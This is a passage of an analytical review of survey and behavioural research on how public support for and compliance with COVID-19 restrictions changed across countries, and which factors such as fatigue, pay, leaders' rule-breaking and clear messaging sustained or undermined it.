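Opinion changed fastest in the first weeks, when people became more willing to accept intrusion. *The fragility of democratic freedoms in the Covid-19 pandemic*, an article in The Loop, draws on repeated surveys of the same people in several countries. It reports that 66 percent of French respondents opposed using mobile phones to track infected people on 16 and 17 March 2020, as France went into lockdown. A week later 46 percent opposed it, and three weeks after that 38 percent did. Deaths were rising steeply in those weeks, and people confined to their homes may also have seen tracking as a way out. Since opinion changed this quickly under threat, it could presumably change back.

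In the United States, support for social distancing fell between April and June 2020 and then stayed level until November, according to earlier surveys reviewed in *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time*. Compliance followed a similar pattern. The first wave had receded in many states by June, so part of the fall in support may have been a reasonable response to a smaller danger. But support had not recovered by November, when infections were far higher than in June.

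The same review describes a British survey in which people still supported every measure on average after the first year, but less strongly. FEPS's *Die Covid-19-Krise* (2023) reports that most opinions in Germany changed little between 2020 and 2021. The larger shifts were towards dissatisfaction with the measures and appeared in every demographic group.

By March 2022, British support for restrictions depended on which restriction the question mentioned. If a vaccine-resistant variant appeared, 48 percent of adults aged 16 to 75 would have supported bringing back earlier restrictions, but only 34 percent would have supported another national lockdown (King's College London's *3 in 10 say they are feeling lonelier now*). Among people aged 16 to 34, 45 percent opposed a new lockdown. The low support does not show that people regretted the earlier lockdowns, because most adults had been vaccinated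 by then and a new one was harder to justify. Another King's College London study found that trust in the government fell in the pandemic's second year, but the public remained willing to obey rules that restricted their freedoms.

New waves revived people's sense of danger. *Risk perception as a motivational resource during the COVID-19 pandemic* tracked Belgian opinion over 20 months. On days when more people were in hospital, respondents considered the disease more severe, and those who did were more likely to want to take precautions for their own reasons. However, perceived risk declined steadily over the 20 months, so each new wave probably had to be worse than the last to cause the same alarm.

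### Fatigue and political discontent

People who are tired of a rule may keep following it but turn against the government that made it. In *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in Denmark, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States, Italy, France, Germany and Hungary. Between September 2020 and July 2021, they surveyed about 500 people in each country once or twice a month, collecting 49,116 responses. The samples came from online panels and matched each country's population by age, sex and region.

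The researchers measured fatigue by asking people how far they agreed that they could not keep up with the restrictions for much longer. In a separate German study, answers to this question correlated at 0.48 with scores on the six-statement Pandemic Fatigue Scale, so the two measures overlap but are not interchangeable.

Pandemic fatigue rose by 5.8 percent of the scale every six months, after accounting for deaths and the strictness of the rules. It was 3.3 points higher when the Oxford Stringency Index was 25.5 points higher, and 2.2 points lower when there were 10.4 more daily deaths per million people. Long periods of strict rules were especially tiring. In Germany and Italy, fatigue fell in spring 2021 as the rules loosened. Loneliness was by far the strongest personal predictor of fatigue.

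Jørgensen and colleagues then examined how fatigue related to six political attitudes. They compared the most fatigued people with the least fatigued. They also used respondents who had answered more than once to estimate how a person's attitudes would change if they went from the bottom of the fatigue scale to the top.

| Attitude | Difference between the most and least fatigued people | Change within the same person |
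|---|---|---|
| Finds the government's response too extreme | +39.5 | +11.6 |
| Worries about democratic rights | +36.2 | +9.3 |
| Believes the government is hiding important information about the virus | +29.1 | +3.1 |
| Supports protests against the restrictions | +27.6 | +8.7 |
| Distrusts the government | +14.2 | +3.8 |
| Wants a strong leader | −3.7 | −1.4 (not significant) |

The figures are percentages of each scale. The changes within the same person are much smaller because they leave out lasting differences between people. For example, someone who has always distrusted politicians may find any government's rules harder to bear.

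The results from following the same people over time are better evidence that fatigue caused discontent, but they are not conclusive, because something else could have caused both. For example, a person who begins to follow an anti-lockdown politician might come to see the rules as both excessive and impossible to keep up with. The researchers found no sign that discontent led to later fatigue, which makes this less of a concern. The evidence is also limited because about half of the repeat respondents were Danish and the surveys missed the first lockdown.

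Fatigue can explain only a small part of the change in public opinion. If moving from the bottom to the top of the fatigue scale makes a person 11.6 points more opposed to restrictions, an average rise of 5.8 points in fatigue would increase opposition by less than 1 point in six months. The effect would be larger among people whose fatigue rose sharply, such as those who became very lonely, and even a minority can be enough people for a protest.

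People seem to have blamed institutions rather than one another for the burden of the pandemic. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* followed individuals in four Western democracies during the first year. As the pandemic burdened them more, they became less satisfied with their political system and more open to populist ideas and misinformation. Their solidarity with other people and their general support for democracy did not decline.

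### The American divide

At the beginning of the pandemic, most Republicans and most Democrats supported limits on gatherings and nonessential businesses. Republicans then became increasingly critical, according to the Pew Research Center report *5 Years Later* (Tyson, Lipka and Deane, 2025). Between spring 2020 and the start of 2022, the share of Republicans who gave public health officials a positive rating fell by 58 percentage points.

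Democrats and Republicans already differed in March 2020. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages* used a survey from 20 to 23 March and found differences in the policies they wanted and in how often they said they washed their hands and kept their distance. This is compatible with early agreement, since majorities in both parties can support a policy while one party is keener on it. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for many demographic and geographic factors, so they did not arise only because Democrats were more likely to live in the big cities that the virus reached first.

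Phone records show a similar division. *A tale of two pandemics* found no partisan gap in overall movement before the pandemic, but one appeared quickly and lasted. It came mainly from trips unrelated to work, so differences in jobs cannot explain most of it. Surveys over ten months found lasting partisan differences in how often people saw friends and in how dangerous they thought the virus was.

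*Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens' mobility during the first period* (Barbalat and Franck, 2022) found that people in more Republican areas moved around more as restrictions tightened and as time passed, but less as deaths increased. They may have objected to being ordered to take precautions more than to the precautions themselves, but the study compares places and cannot show what individuals were thinking.

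Party leaders probably widened the gap. According to research summarised in *Conservative Media Use and COVID-19 Related Behavior*, states with Republican governors were slower to announce distancing rules. Counties that had voted heavily for Donald Trump in 2016 cut their nonessential travel less and were less likely to follow stay-at-home orders, and the difference in following orders grew over time. On 17 April 2020, the day after his administration published guidelines for a gradual reopening, Trump called on his followers to "LIBERATE" Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia, three states with Democratic governors.

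Those posts cannot have created a divide that already existed in March, although Trump had been playing down the virus before then. It is also hard to tell how much voters followed their leaders and how much leaders repeated what voters already believed. In Pew's 2024 survey, 59 percent of Republicans said Trump had got the risks about right, while 81 percent of Democrats said he had not taken them seriously enough. Trump's statements may have shaped people's views of the virus, or people may have judged him by views they already held.

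Americans also lost confidence in scientists. Between April 2020 and October 2023, the share with at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public interest fell from 87 to 73 percent. Among Republicans it fell from 85 to 61 percent, and Tyson and colleagues attribute most of the overall decline to this drop.

### Protests in democracies and in China

Open opposition began within weeks of the first lockdowns. In April 2020, protesters in cars jammed the streets around Michigan's state capitol. Tens of thousands marched in Berlin that August, and a new curfew set off several nights of rioting in Dutch cities in January 2021. In early 2022, lorry drivers and their supporters occupied the centre of Ottawa for about three weeks, at first to protest against a vaccination rule for crossing the border.

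Protests are weak evidence of what most people want, because even a very large crowd is a tiny fraction of the population. But sympathy for protesters can spread more widely. In January 2022, the German polling institute IfD Allensbach reported in *Wachsende Gereiztheit* that more people understood why others were demonstrating against the measures, though this doesn't mean they agreed with the protesters. It also reported that a majority thought the pandemic had changed society for the worse.

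Hardship seems to have contributed to the anger. In *The psychological burden of the COVID-19 pandemic is associated with anti-systemic attitudes*, Bartusevičius, Bor and colleagues (2021) surveyed people twice and linked this burden to hostility towards the political order and to political violence. Lackner and Sunde (2025) studied the United States from February to August 2020 and found that people who lost their jobs became more anxious, more aggressive and more pessimistic about the economy, largely regardless of party. Many of the protests in those months were about the police killing of George Floyd, so the total amount of unrest is a poor measure of opposition to lockdowns.

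In China, surveys were a poor guide to discontent because criticising government policy could be dangerous. *Prevalence and influencing factors of pandemic fatigue among Chinese public in Xi'an* used 1,354 questionnaires from January and February 2022, around the end of a month-long lockdown of the city. Nearly half of respondents reported pandemic fatigue. Their main complaint was being sick of hearing about COVID-19, which was fairly safe to admit, unlike wanting the whole policy to end.

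Discontent became visible in November 2022, after an apartment fire killed ten people in Urumqi, a city that had spent months under restrictions. Many people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims or delayed the rescue, but officials denied this. Crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and many protesters held up blank sheets of paper to mock censorship. Less than two weeks later, the government dropped most of its zero-Covid rules.

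The protests showed that some people were angry enough to take a serious risk, but not how many others agreed with them. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* suggests that repeated lockdowns and mass testing in 2022 could have made Chinese residents more weary. The government also had other reasons to change course, since its controls were already failing to stop the virus from spreading.

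### The preparedness paradox

Critics of restrictions often argued that the danger had been exaggerated. One possible explanation for this belief is the preparedness paradox, in which a precaution that works makes the threat look exaggerated and so weakens support for the precaution.

Suppose an epidemic would kill 10,000 people without restrictions, and restrictions prevent 9,000 of those deaths. Someone who judges the danger by the remaining 1,000 deaths will think the restrictions were out of proportion. If the restrictions had prevented only 5,000 deaths, the same person would think them more justified, although they would have achieved less.

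There is fairly good evidence that restrictions become harder to bear when the danger looks smaller. Belgians thought the disease less severe when fewer people were in hospital, and people in the eight-country study reported more fatigue when deaths were low. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report* (October 2024), from an independent inquiry in Australia, says that restrictions became less acceptable there in the second year because outbreaks tended to be short and infection rates stayed low. It warns that the more effective restrictions are and the longer they last, the more distrust they may create.

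But people can reasonably want looser rules when fewer people are dying. The paradox applies only if they overlook what the precautions prevented, and there is much less evidence of that. The Australian inquiry also heard many other reasons for the loss of trust, including vaccine mandates, unexplained differences between states, and governments' reluctance to publish the advice behind their decisions. Success does not always undermine support, since New Zealanders' greater satisfaction with their government outlasted the first outbreak.

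Political loyalty explains better than the paradox why many Americans think the news media exaggerated the risks of COVID-19. In 2024, 54 percent of US adults told Pew that the media had done so at least slightly, including eight in ten Republicans and three in ten Democrats. If people believed this mainly because precautions had kept deaths low, the belief should be rarer in a country where more than a million people died, and it should not divide so sharply by party.

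Support could have fallen because people overlooked the benefits of restrictions or because they thought the restrictions had served their purpose. Researchers could have tested for the paradox directly by asking people throughout the pandemic how many would have died without restrictions. If the paradox was occurring, these estimates should have fallen most where restrictions worked best.

Acting late may be worse for public support than acting early, even if success makes people impatient. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a strict early response can make an outbreak less severe and so reduce the need for restrictions later.

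### The verdict five years later

British support for the lockdowns continued after they ended. In March 2023, 54 percent of 10,000 voters disagreed that lockdowns had been a mistake and 27 percent agreed, according to UnHerd's *Three years on* (2023). UnHerd has published fierce criticism of lockdowns, so it had little reason to exaggerate their popularity. In October 2024, 65 percent of 4,891 adults said the government should have imposed lockdowns and 23 percent said it should not have, according to YouGov's *Do you think in retrospect the government should or should not have* (2024).

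YouGov's *While the public say the Conservatives handled the pandemic badly* reports that in March 2025, 71 percent said it had been right to impose the national lockdowns. These three results do not prove that support grew, because the questions differed. The 2023 question was whether people agreed with a criticism, and 19 percent chose the neutral answer. But none of the polls comes close to showing a majority against lockdowns.

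In the 2025 poll, most people also approved of compulsory masks in public places (78 percent) and of closing schools to most pupils (66 percent). Even among people who had school-age children at the time, 61 percent approved of the closures. The least popular policy was Eat Out to Help Out, a government subsidy for restaurant meals in August 2020. Most people had supported it at the time, but in the 2025 poll 50 percent called it wrong and 35 percent called it right. It was also the policy in the poll that most obviously encouraged people to mix.

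Only 38 percent of the same respondents said the government had handled the pandemic well, and 56 percent said it had done badly. But 35 percent thought it had not been strict enough and only 22 percent thought it had been too strict, so criticism of a government's handling of the pandemic is a bad measure of opposition to restrictions. In November 2025, the month the Covid-19 Inquiry published its critical report on political decisions, YouGov's *In retrospect, how well or badly do you think the UK government* (2025) found that 65 percent thought the government had done badly.

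Americans are more divided. In October 2024, Pew asked 9,593 adults about the restrictions on public activity in their area.

| Restrictions in my area | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have been fewer | 38% | 62% | 15% |
| Were about right | 44% | | 59% |
| Should have been more | 18% | | about 25% |

Sixty-two percent of Americans thought the restrictions had been about right or too few, but a clear majority of Republicans thought there had been too many. Republicans were also more likely to think schools had stayed closed for too long, with 55 percent saying so compared with 17 percent of Democrats. People were judging the rules where they lived, and those rules varied widely, so a Texan and a Californian who gave the same answer may have had very different restrictions in mind.

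In Germany, the argument has partly moved on to whether there should be an official review. DW's *COVID-19* (2025) reports that five years after the first lockdown, the country was still divided over how its leaders had managed the pandemic. The magazine Blätter cites a December 2024 poll in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate in which only 38 percent considered an intensive review of pandemic policy necessary. Felber (2025), writing in an Austrian newspaper, cites a national German poll in which 55 percent wanted a comprehensive one. The different populations and wordings could explain the gap. People may want a review because they think the restrictions were too harsh or too weak, or because they want to prepare for the next pandemic.

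Felber also cites a survey, apparently Austrian, in which more people called lockdowns, school closures and compulsory vaccination "absolutely wrong" than "absolutely right". The respondents may have judged these measures more harshly than people in Britain did, but this result counts only the two extreme answers, while the British polls also included people with milder opinions.

### How present opinions change memories

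Polls taken years later are reliable only if people can remember what the pandemic was like. To test whether they can, Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues asked 1,644 German adults in late 2022 to recall survey answers they had given in 2020 or early 2021 about the danger, their trust in the government and whether the measures were exaggerated (*Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased*, 2023).

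People's memories followed their current opinions. For example, when they recalled how likely they had thought they were to be infected, their answers were closely related to their estimates in 2022, but not to their original estimates. Vaccinated people recalled an average of 4.30 on a seven-point scale, but their original average was 3.68. They remembered having been more worried than they were, especially those who were proud of being vaccinated. Unvaccinated people who identified strongly with that choice remembered having been less worried than they had been.

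A second study, of 3,105 people in Germany and Austria, tried to correct these errors. Neither telling people about the bias nor giving them better odds of winning a share of a 100-euro prize significantly improved their accuracy. In a third study, of 906 vaccinated Germans, the researchers offered half the participants a chance of winning 25 euros for accurate recall, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. The money did not clearly help people remember what time of day they had taken the earlier survey, a fact nobody has a reason to distort. The researchers conclude that the errors about the pandemic were partly motivated. But people may have had no memory of the time of day, in which case no payment could have helped.

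People with more biased memories also held more extreme opinions of what politicians had done, in both directions. The correlations were modest, between 0.24 and 0.36, and do not show whether the memories or the opinions came first. Someone who now thinks lockdowns were pointless may remember having felt safe in 2020, and that memory then seems to confirm their opinion.

This bias makes the later polls harder to interpret. A Republican who says in 2024 that there should have been fewer restrictions may have supported them in March 2020 and forgotten it. The same bias could make the British results too favourable, because most adults were vaccinated and vaccinated people tend to remember more danger than they felt at the time. Polls from 2020 are a much better record of what people would accept while the threat was new. Later polls may be more useful for predicting how people will react to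 the next pandemic, since they will presumably act on their memory of this one.

### Would people accept restrictions again?

Most British people say they would comply with a lockdown in a new pandemic at least as much as they did in 2020. PoliticsHome's *Public Likely To Comply With Lockdown Measures To Halt New Pandemic* (2025) reports a March 2025 poll of 2,205 people by the polling company Savanta, in which 38 percent said they would be more likely to comply than in 2020, 36 percent said they would comply to the same extent, and 22 percent said they would be less likely to. Savanta's research director suggested that some of the 38 percent were tacitly admitting that they had not followed the rules the first time.

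A majority would support a full lockdown lasting between four and 16 weeks against an unknown disease, but support fell considerably for anything longer. Half of intending Labour voters said they would be more likely to comply than in 2020, compared with a quarter of those who intended to vote for the right-wing party Reform UK.

In their final study, Sprengholz and colleagues asked 5,121 people in ten countries whether they would comply with regulations in a future pandemic. The share with strong intentions to comply ranged from 49 percent in Japan to 84 percent in Mexico. In every country except Japan, people who thought more highly of past policy were more willing to comply. The share with a strong desire to punish politicians for how they had handled the pandemic ranged from 19 percent in Sweden to 49 percent in Mexico, and between 12 and 27 percent wanted to punish scientists.

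The Australian inquiry was more pessimistic than these polls. Its summary, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, says that many of the measures "are unlikely to be accepted by the population again" because trust has eroded. This is a judgement about the future, not a measurement of how many Australians would refuse. The summary urges the government to plan for the country as it is now rather than as it was before the pandemic. The inquiry drew on public submissions and focus groups, among other evidence, and people with a grievance may be more likely to come forward.

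The inquiry notes that Australia's pandemic plans had left out restrictions because planners believed people would not follow them, but in 2020 most people did. Frightened people accepted measures they might have rejected in a poll a year earlier. In France, opposition to phone tracking similarly fell sharply within a month. So a survey taken in a calm year may underestimate what people would accept in the first weeks of a new emergency.

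Support for restrictions during COVID-19 may also overestimate how long people could keep following them in a future outbreak. In Britain, the share of households who said they were managing less well financially rose sharply in 2021 and 2022 as energy and food prices went up. BR-UK's *Factors since C19 that may affect public responses to H5N1* (2026), a briefing on how the public might respond to a bird flu outbreak, warns that poorer people may be less able to follow health guidelines that threaten their income.

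## What kept people willing, and what undermined it?

In the last week of February 2020, when Israel had five confirmed cases of COVID-19, 94 percent of adults in one survey said they would quarantine at home for two weeks if a medical official asked them to and the state replaced their lost wages. Fewer than 57 percent said they would do so without compensation. Compensation, fair treatment, realistic expectations about when restrictions would end, clear rules, and visible success may all have helped keep people willing, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

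### Pay and self-isolation

The Israeli figures come from *Income assurances are a crucial factor in determining public compliance* (Bodas and Peleg, 2020), which surveyed 563 people in February and a separate sample of 511 in the third week of March. By then Israel had 677 cases, and the share of people willing to quarantine without pay had risen to 71 percent. People were more willing to do so if they worried more about the virus or trusted the Ministry of Health more, and both worry and trust had increased since February.

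Most of the people who changed their answer when asked about quarantine without pay became unsure rather than refusing. Only about 11 percent in February and 7 percent in March said they would not quarantine. The question order may also have exaggerated the effect, because everyone heard the paid version first and the unpaid version then drew attention to the missing money. It would have been fairer to split the sample randomly in half and ask each half only one version. The survey measures what people thought they would do, so it cannot show how much pay changes behaviour.

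Bodas, Wine and Peleg (2023), in *Public conformism with health regulation is crumbling*, repeated the questions until January 2022.

| | Would quarantine with pay | Would quarantine without pay | Trust the ministry's health instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 94% | under 57% | 53% |
| March 2020 | 96% | 71% | 75% |
| January 2022 | 81% | 38% | 25% |

Pay made the least difference in March 2020, when people were most worried and most trusting, and the most difference in January 2022, when they were least so. By then, most Israelis had also been vaccinated, the Omicron variant was milder, and 63 percent of respondents had already been through a quarantine.

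*Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) analysed 37 surveys of about 2,000 people each, from March 2020 to January 2021. About 70 percent of people without symptoms said they would stay at home if they developed them, but only 20 percent of people who had recently had symptoms said they had not left home since the symptoms began. This is close to the 18 percent that Reicher and Drury cite.

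That measure was too strict, because it counted an outing on the eleventh day as a failure when people had to isolate for only ten. From late October the surveys also asked when people had first gone out. In the last survey, 31 percent of the 83 people with symptoms had not left home at all, but 52 percent had stayed in for the required ten days. Even 52 percent is well below the 71 percent who said in the same survey that they would isolate.

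Lack of money explains less of this gap than one might expect. On the harsher measure, each extra point on a hardship scale from 3 to 15 was associated with 9 percent lower odds of isolating fully. On the fairer measure the link disappeared, though that analysis covered a third as many people and could have missed a modest effect. When people explained why they had gone out, 15.8 percent mentioned work, 21.5 percent groceries or a pharmacy, 14.5 percent the mildness of their symptoms, and 12.2 percent boredom. Sick pay would help those who went out for work, and deliveries would help those who needed groceries, but neither would persuade people who think the illness is trivial.

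These correlations are based on self-reports and don't show whether money kept infected people at home. New York City's high compliance doesn't show this either, because the city offered other help as well as money. The best test would be to pay a random half of infected people and compare how many in each half stayed at home.

### The Cummings affair

On 22 May 2020, two British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had broken the lockdown by driving 420 km to his family's estate with his child and his wife, who was thought to have COVID-19. Johnson defended him and Cummings kept his job, although some other officials caught breaking the rules, including Scotland's chief medical officer, had resigned.

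In *The Cummings effect*, Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020) measured the damage to public confidence using the University College London study that later tracked individual compliance. Between 24 April and 11 June, 40,597 people completed 220,755 surveys, rating their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7. People in England rated the UK government, and people in Scotland and Wales rated their own governments.

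Confidence in the government fell by 0.4 points in England between 21 and 25 May, according to City A.M.'s *Dominic Cummings' lockdown trip harmed confidence in Covid-19 response*. It fell fastest on 25 May, when Cummings made a televised statement and Google searches for his name peaked. There was no similar fall in Scotland or Wales. Confidence in the health service and in access to food and medicine did not fall either, so the cause was not a general loss of optimism. Confidence in the government in England had still not recovered by mid-June.

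This is fairly strong causal evidence, because any other cause of the drop would have had to affect only the UK government, and only in those few days. But earlier events may have made the damage worse, and a government that people trusted more might have lost less confidence. Confidence in England had already fallen after the government announced on 10 May that it would begin to ease the lockdown. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to non-peer reviewed survey about the Cummings effect*, the sociologist Robert Dingwall suggests that the journey was a "last straw" after earlier breaches by other public figures.

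Whether compliance also fell is much less certain. Fancourt and colleagues report that it was already declining before 22 May, and that the gap between England and the other two nations widened over the next three weeks. But England was also easing its rules faster, which could have made people there less careful. Calcea (2020), in *Has there been a "Cummings effect" on lockdown compliance?*, reports a sharp rise in driving and walking in Apple's phone records while the story was in the news, but warns that a causal link is hard to prove. People in England had recently gained the right to unlimited exercise, and the story broke just before a bank holiday weekend.

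The Cummings affair may have pushed people in opposite directions. Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2020), in *Public compliance and COVID-19*, surveyed about 1,000 people in ten British cities in early June. Nearly all had heard the story, 84 percent of those thought Cummings's actions were unjustified, and 68 percent said they were angry. People who thought bending the rules was acceptable were less likely to keep their distance or to say they would cooperate with contact tracers, and more likely to think that people in power bend the rules. But angry people complied more than others.

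Both findings are correlations. People who had followed the rules carefully for two months had more reason to be angry, so the anger may not have made anyone more careful. Compliance did not collapse afterwards. In each situation the survey asked about, at least 90 percent of the panel said they often or very often kept their distance. Most people in the University College London study said they were still complying about as well the following winter. The affair clearly damaged trust, but its effect on compliance was probably small.

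### The Downing Street parties

News of gatherings at Downing Street during the lockdowns emerged in late 2021. City, University of London's *What was everyone else doing while Downing Street was hosting work gatherings* (2022) describes people scrolling through old photographs to see what they had been doing in May 2020. Some had had to leave relatives to die alone, and those who had given up most had the strongest reason to feel cheated.

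The parties are a poor test of whether unfairness reduces compliance, because England had already lifted most legal limits on social contact in July 2021. Their effect on trust is also hard to isolate. The last survey in *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* ran from 25 November to 13 December 2021, just as the allegations were emerging, but Omicron was also spreading and the government was bringing back some rules. The researchers think the parties probably eroded trust further, but are unsure whether more trust would have improved compliance. Any damage may not become apparent until a government asks for similar sacrifices again.

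### Missed end dates

The Italian government first said its national lockdown would end on 3 April 2020, then extended it to 13 April and again to 3 May. In *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures*, Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 900 people at each of three points between mid-March and late April. Participants said whether they expected the lockdown to end on the official date, a few weeks later, a few months later, or at no fixed time. They also considered three possible extensions, in random order, and said whether each would make them isolate more, less or the same.

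For every length of extension, between 63 and 70 percent of people said they would carry on as before. The share who would isolate less rose from 12.4 percent for an extension of a few weeks to 19.5 percent for an indefinite one. The researchers compared each extension with what the person had expected. In the table, a figure of 2 means that the ratio of people planning a change to people planning none was twice as high as when the extension matched expectations.

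| Extension compared with expectation | Planned to comply more | Planned to comply less |
|---|---|---|
| Much shorter | 1.38 | 1.03 |
| Shorter | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| As expected | 1 | 1 |
| Longer | 0.87 | 1.54 |
| Much longer | 0.69 | 2.03 |

Bad surprises affected people's plans to comply more than good ones did. The reaction was strongest among people who had believed the official date, with a figure of 2.65 for planning to comply less. In March only about 3 percent believed the official date. By late April nearly 40 percent did, so another extension then would have disappointed far more people. Missing an official date probably hurts compliance most when the public has come to believe it.

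The evidence is partly causal. Longer extensions seem to have reduced people's stated willingness, because the order of the scenarios was random and the results were similar when the researchers used only the first one each person saw. But the researchers could not assign expectations at random. People who expected an early end may have been less worried about the virus, and therefore more likely to resist any extension. The effect of surprise remained after the researchers adjusted for worry, but it was smaller when they also adjusted for the expectations themselves.

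Phone records fit the idea that repeated lockdown extensions wore down compliance. Italians kept apart after the first extension and began to mix more after the second. By then, however, the weather was better and deaths were falling, which could also explain the change.

In February 2021, SPI-B, the British government's behavioural science group, advised ministers to set realistic expectations about how long restrictions would last and how suddenly they might return. Almost any timetable would have disappointed some people, because expectations varied widely. SPI-B's paper, *Behavioural and social considerations when reducing restrictions* (2021), cites a poll in which 26 percent of people expected life to be normal by August 2021 and 34 percent did not expect it until 2022.

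### From "Stay Home" to "Stay Alert"

The slogan of the first British lockdown, "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives", contained a specific instruction. In May 2020 the government replaced it in England with "Stay Alert, Control the Virus, Save Lives", which left people to work out what staying alert involved. "Hands, Face, Space" followed in September, and by March 2021 it had become "Hands, Face, Space, Fresh Air". Hallett reproduces all four slogans in the Covid-19 Inquiry's report.

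The rules also became harder to follow. In less than four months from September 2020, people in England went from a limit of six at social gatherings to three regional tiers, a national lockdown, the tiers again, a fourth tier, and another national lockdown. Jackson and colleagues had already found that people were less sure whom they could meet in early June 2020 than in mid-May.

It is hard to tell how much this confusion mattered. When England announced its easing on 10 May, confidence in the government fell there but did not clearly fall in Scotland and Wales, whose leaders kept both the lockdown and the old message. England's less clear message could explain the difference, but so could objections to the easing itself, which the Scottish and Welsh leaders had called risky. In *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19*, people who found official communications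 less clear also trusted the government less. Either could cause the other, since people who distrust a government may pay less attention to its announcements.

Simple rules also tend to be strict. A ban on nearly everything is easy to state, and every freedom a government restores adds a condition or an exception. England's rules became complicated partly because the government was asking less of people, at a time when they were also less afraid. Comparing compliance before and after the change is therefore not enough to isolate the effect of clarity.

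Even a clear rule depends on how the government interprets it. *Lockdown* (2025), a book chapter on how the government lost trust, argues that the instruction to stay at home remained clear after officials listed exceptions such as buying food and exercising. When Johnson defended Cummings, he said that people with exceptional childcare problems could vary their arrangements. Parents who had managed without help for two months may well have wondered whether they had misunderstood the rules.

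SPI-B accepted that messages would become more complex as restrictions eased, and recommended explaining the principles behind the rules. Someone who knows that the virus spreads in stale indoor air can judge situations the rules don't cover. The group also warned of "alert fatigue", in which people stop noticing important changes because there are so many minor ones. It wanted similar activities to have similar rules. Earlier easing had confused people, for example by opening schools but not gyms, and had favoured those who liked going to pubs over those who most wanted to see their families.

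SPI-B was highly confident that the public would judge the government's priorities by the order in which it eased restrictions, but only moderately confident that explaining the reasons became more important as messages grew more complex. Its paper summarises expert judgement and includes no experiment comparing rules given with and without explanations. Hallett notes that the government left communications out of SPI-B's remit when it set up the group because it considered them an operational matter. She thinks officials confused writing the messages, which was their job, with the behavioural science behind them, which should have stayed with the scientists.

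### Aiming for zero cases

New Zealand and the Australian state of Victoria gave people the unusually clear goal of having no cases in the community. New Zealand reached it in June 2020. People could see what they had gained, because they were going to concerts and offices while much of the world was still social distancing. They remained satisfied with the government after the first outbreak, and the governing Labour Party won a parliamentary majority that October.

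Victoria had to eliminate the virus twice. After it escaped from hotels used to quarantine travellers, Melbourne spent almost 16 weeks in lockdown from July 2020, much of it under a night curfew and a limit on how far people could travel from home. New cases fell from about 700 a day at the peak to none in late October. Most people must have kept complying for nearly four months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that compliance soon wears out. But Victoria also enforced its rules strictly, with heavy fines, so this does not show that the goal of elimination alone kept people going.

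The more infectious Delta variant ended both strategies. In August 2021 Melbourne and Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, went back into lockdown, and this time cases did not return to zero. Victoria's premier, Daniel Andrews, gave up the goal of zero cases at the start of September, and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, began to move away from it a month later. Both governments tied the end of lockdown to vaccination. People could again follow their progress toward a goal, and the great majority of adults in both places got vaccinated.

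Open anger also grew. Construction workers and others protested in Melbourne that September, and protesters occupied the grounds of New Zealand's parliament for about three weeks in early 2022. Compulsory vaccination was a central complaint in both cases, so the protests are weak evidence of how people felt about giving up elimination. Election results are also inconclusive. Victorians re-elected Andrews's government in 2022, while New Zealand's Labour Party lost heavily in 2023, when the cost of living was a major issue.

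The case that visible success kept people willing is therefore the weakest of the five. It rests on two places that could close their borders more easily than most, and it has no comparison group. The Australian inquiry suggests that success can also reduce support. Success may have maintained support in New Zealand because it ended restrictions there, whereas Australians who faced another lockdown after every small outbreak had less to show for their efforts.

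### What people believe about one another

People's willingness also depends on what they think everyone else is doing. *In science we (should) trust* (Bicchieri, Fatas and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 11,558 people in nine countries in April and May 2020. Participants read about someone like themselves in a similar country and rated from 1 to 10 how likely that person was to keep their distance from others. The researchers randomly varied whether "most" or "few" residents were complying, and whether most or few thought people should.

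| | Most approve of complying | Few approve of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Most comply | 7.63 | 5.78 |
| Few comply | 6.08 | 4.88 |

The predictions for staying at home were almost identical. Participants judged compliance about 55 percent more likely when most people both complied and approved than when few did either. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good causal evidence about their predictions, but they were judging a fictional person and might behave differently themselves.

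People may have underestimated how many others were following the rules. In the same survey, 97 percent of respondents said they were keeping their distance after their countries locked down, but on average respondents thought only 70 percent of others were. Some of the 97 percent were probably exaggerating. *Fatigue during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of young Swiss adults, found that believing others kept the rules was one of the strongest predictors of keeping them.

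These beliefs could strengthen the effect of each of the five conditions. Someone who knows that sick colleagues get paid leave can expect them to stay at home. People who hear that a senior official has broken the rules may suspect that many others are breaking them too. If the government extends a lockdown, people may wonder whether their neighbours will put up with it. If the rules are confusing, people cannot easily tell who is following them. A fall to zero cases is convincing proof that most people did their part. No study has tested these connections directly, although the 14-country study found that distancing held up better where people trusted one another.

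Once people stop expecting others to comply, a new wave may not restore that expectation. *Risk, sanctions and norm change* followed residents of Italy's Lazio region while the official rule was to stay at least one metre apart. Throughout, residents thought that others believed in keeping that distance. But the distance they expected others to actually keep fell from 103 cm in June 2021 to 92 cm in mid-November. Weekly deaths rose from 7 in August 2021 to 123 by February 2022, yet the expected distance rose only slightly after November and stayed below a metre.

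People who have confidence in others can also be tempted to leave the effort to them, especially if they doubt the danger. Bicchieri and colleagues found that among people with little trust in science, 43 percent of those who thought compliance was widespread said they were fully complying after the lockdown began, compared with 82 percent of those who thought fewer others complied. In the experiment, however, distrustful participants also predicted more compliance when most people complied and approved. Trust in science still made a much larger difference to predictions in that situation than trust in government did, at 23 percent compared with 4 percent for distancing.

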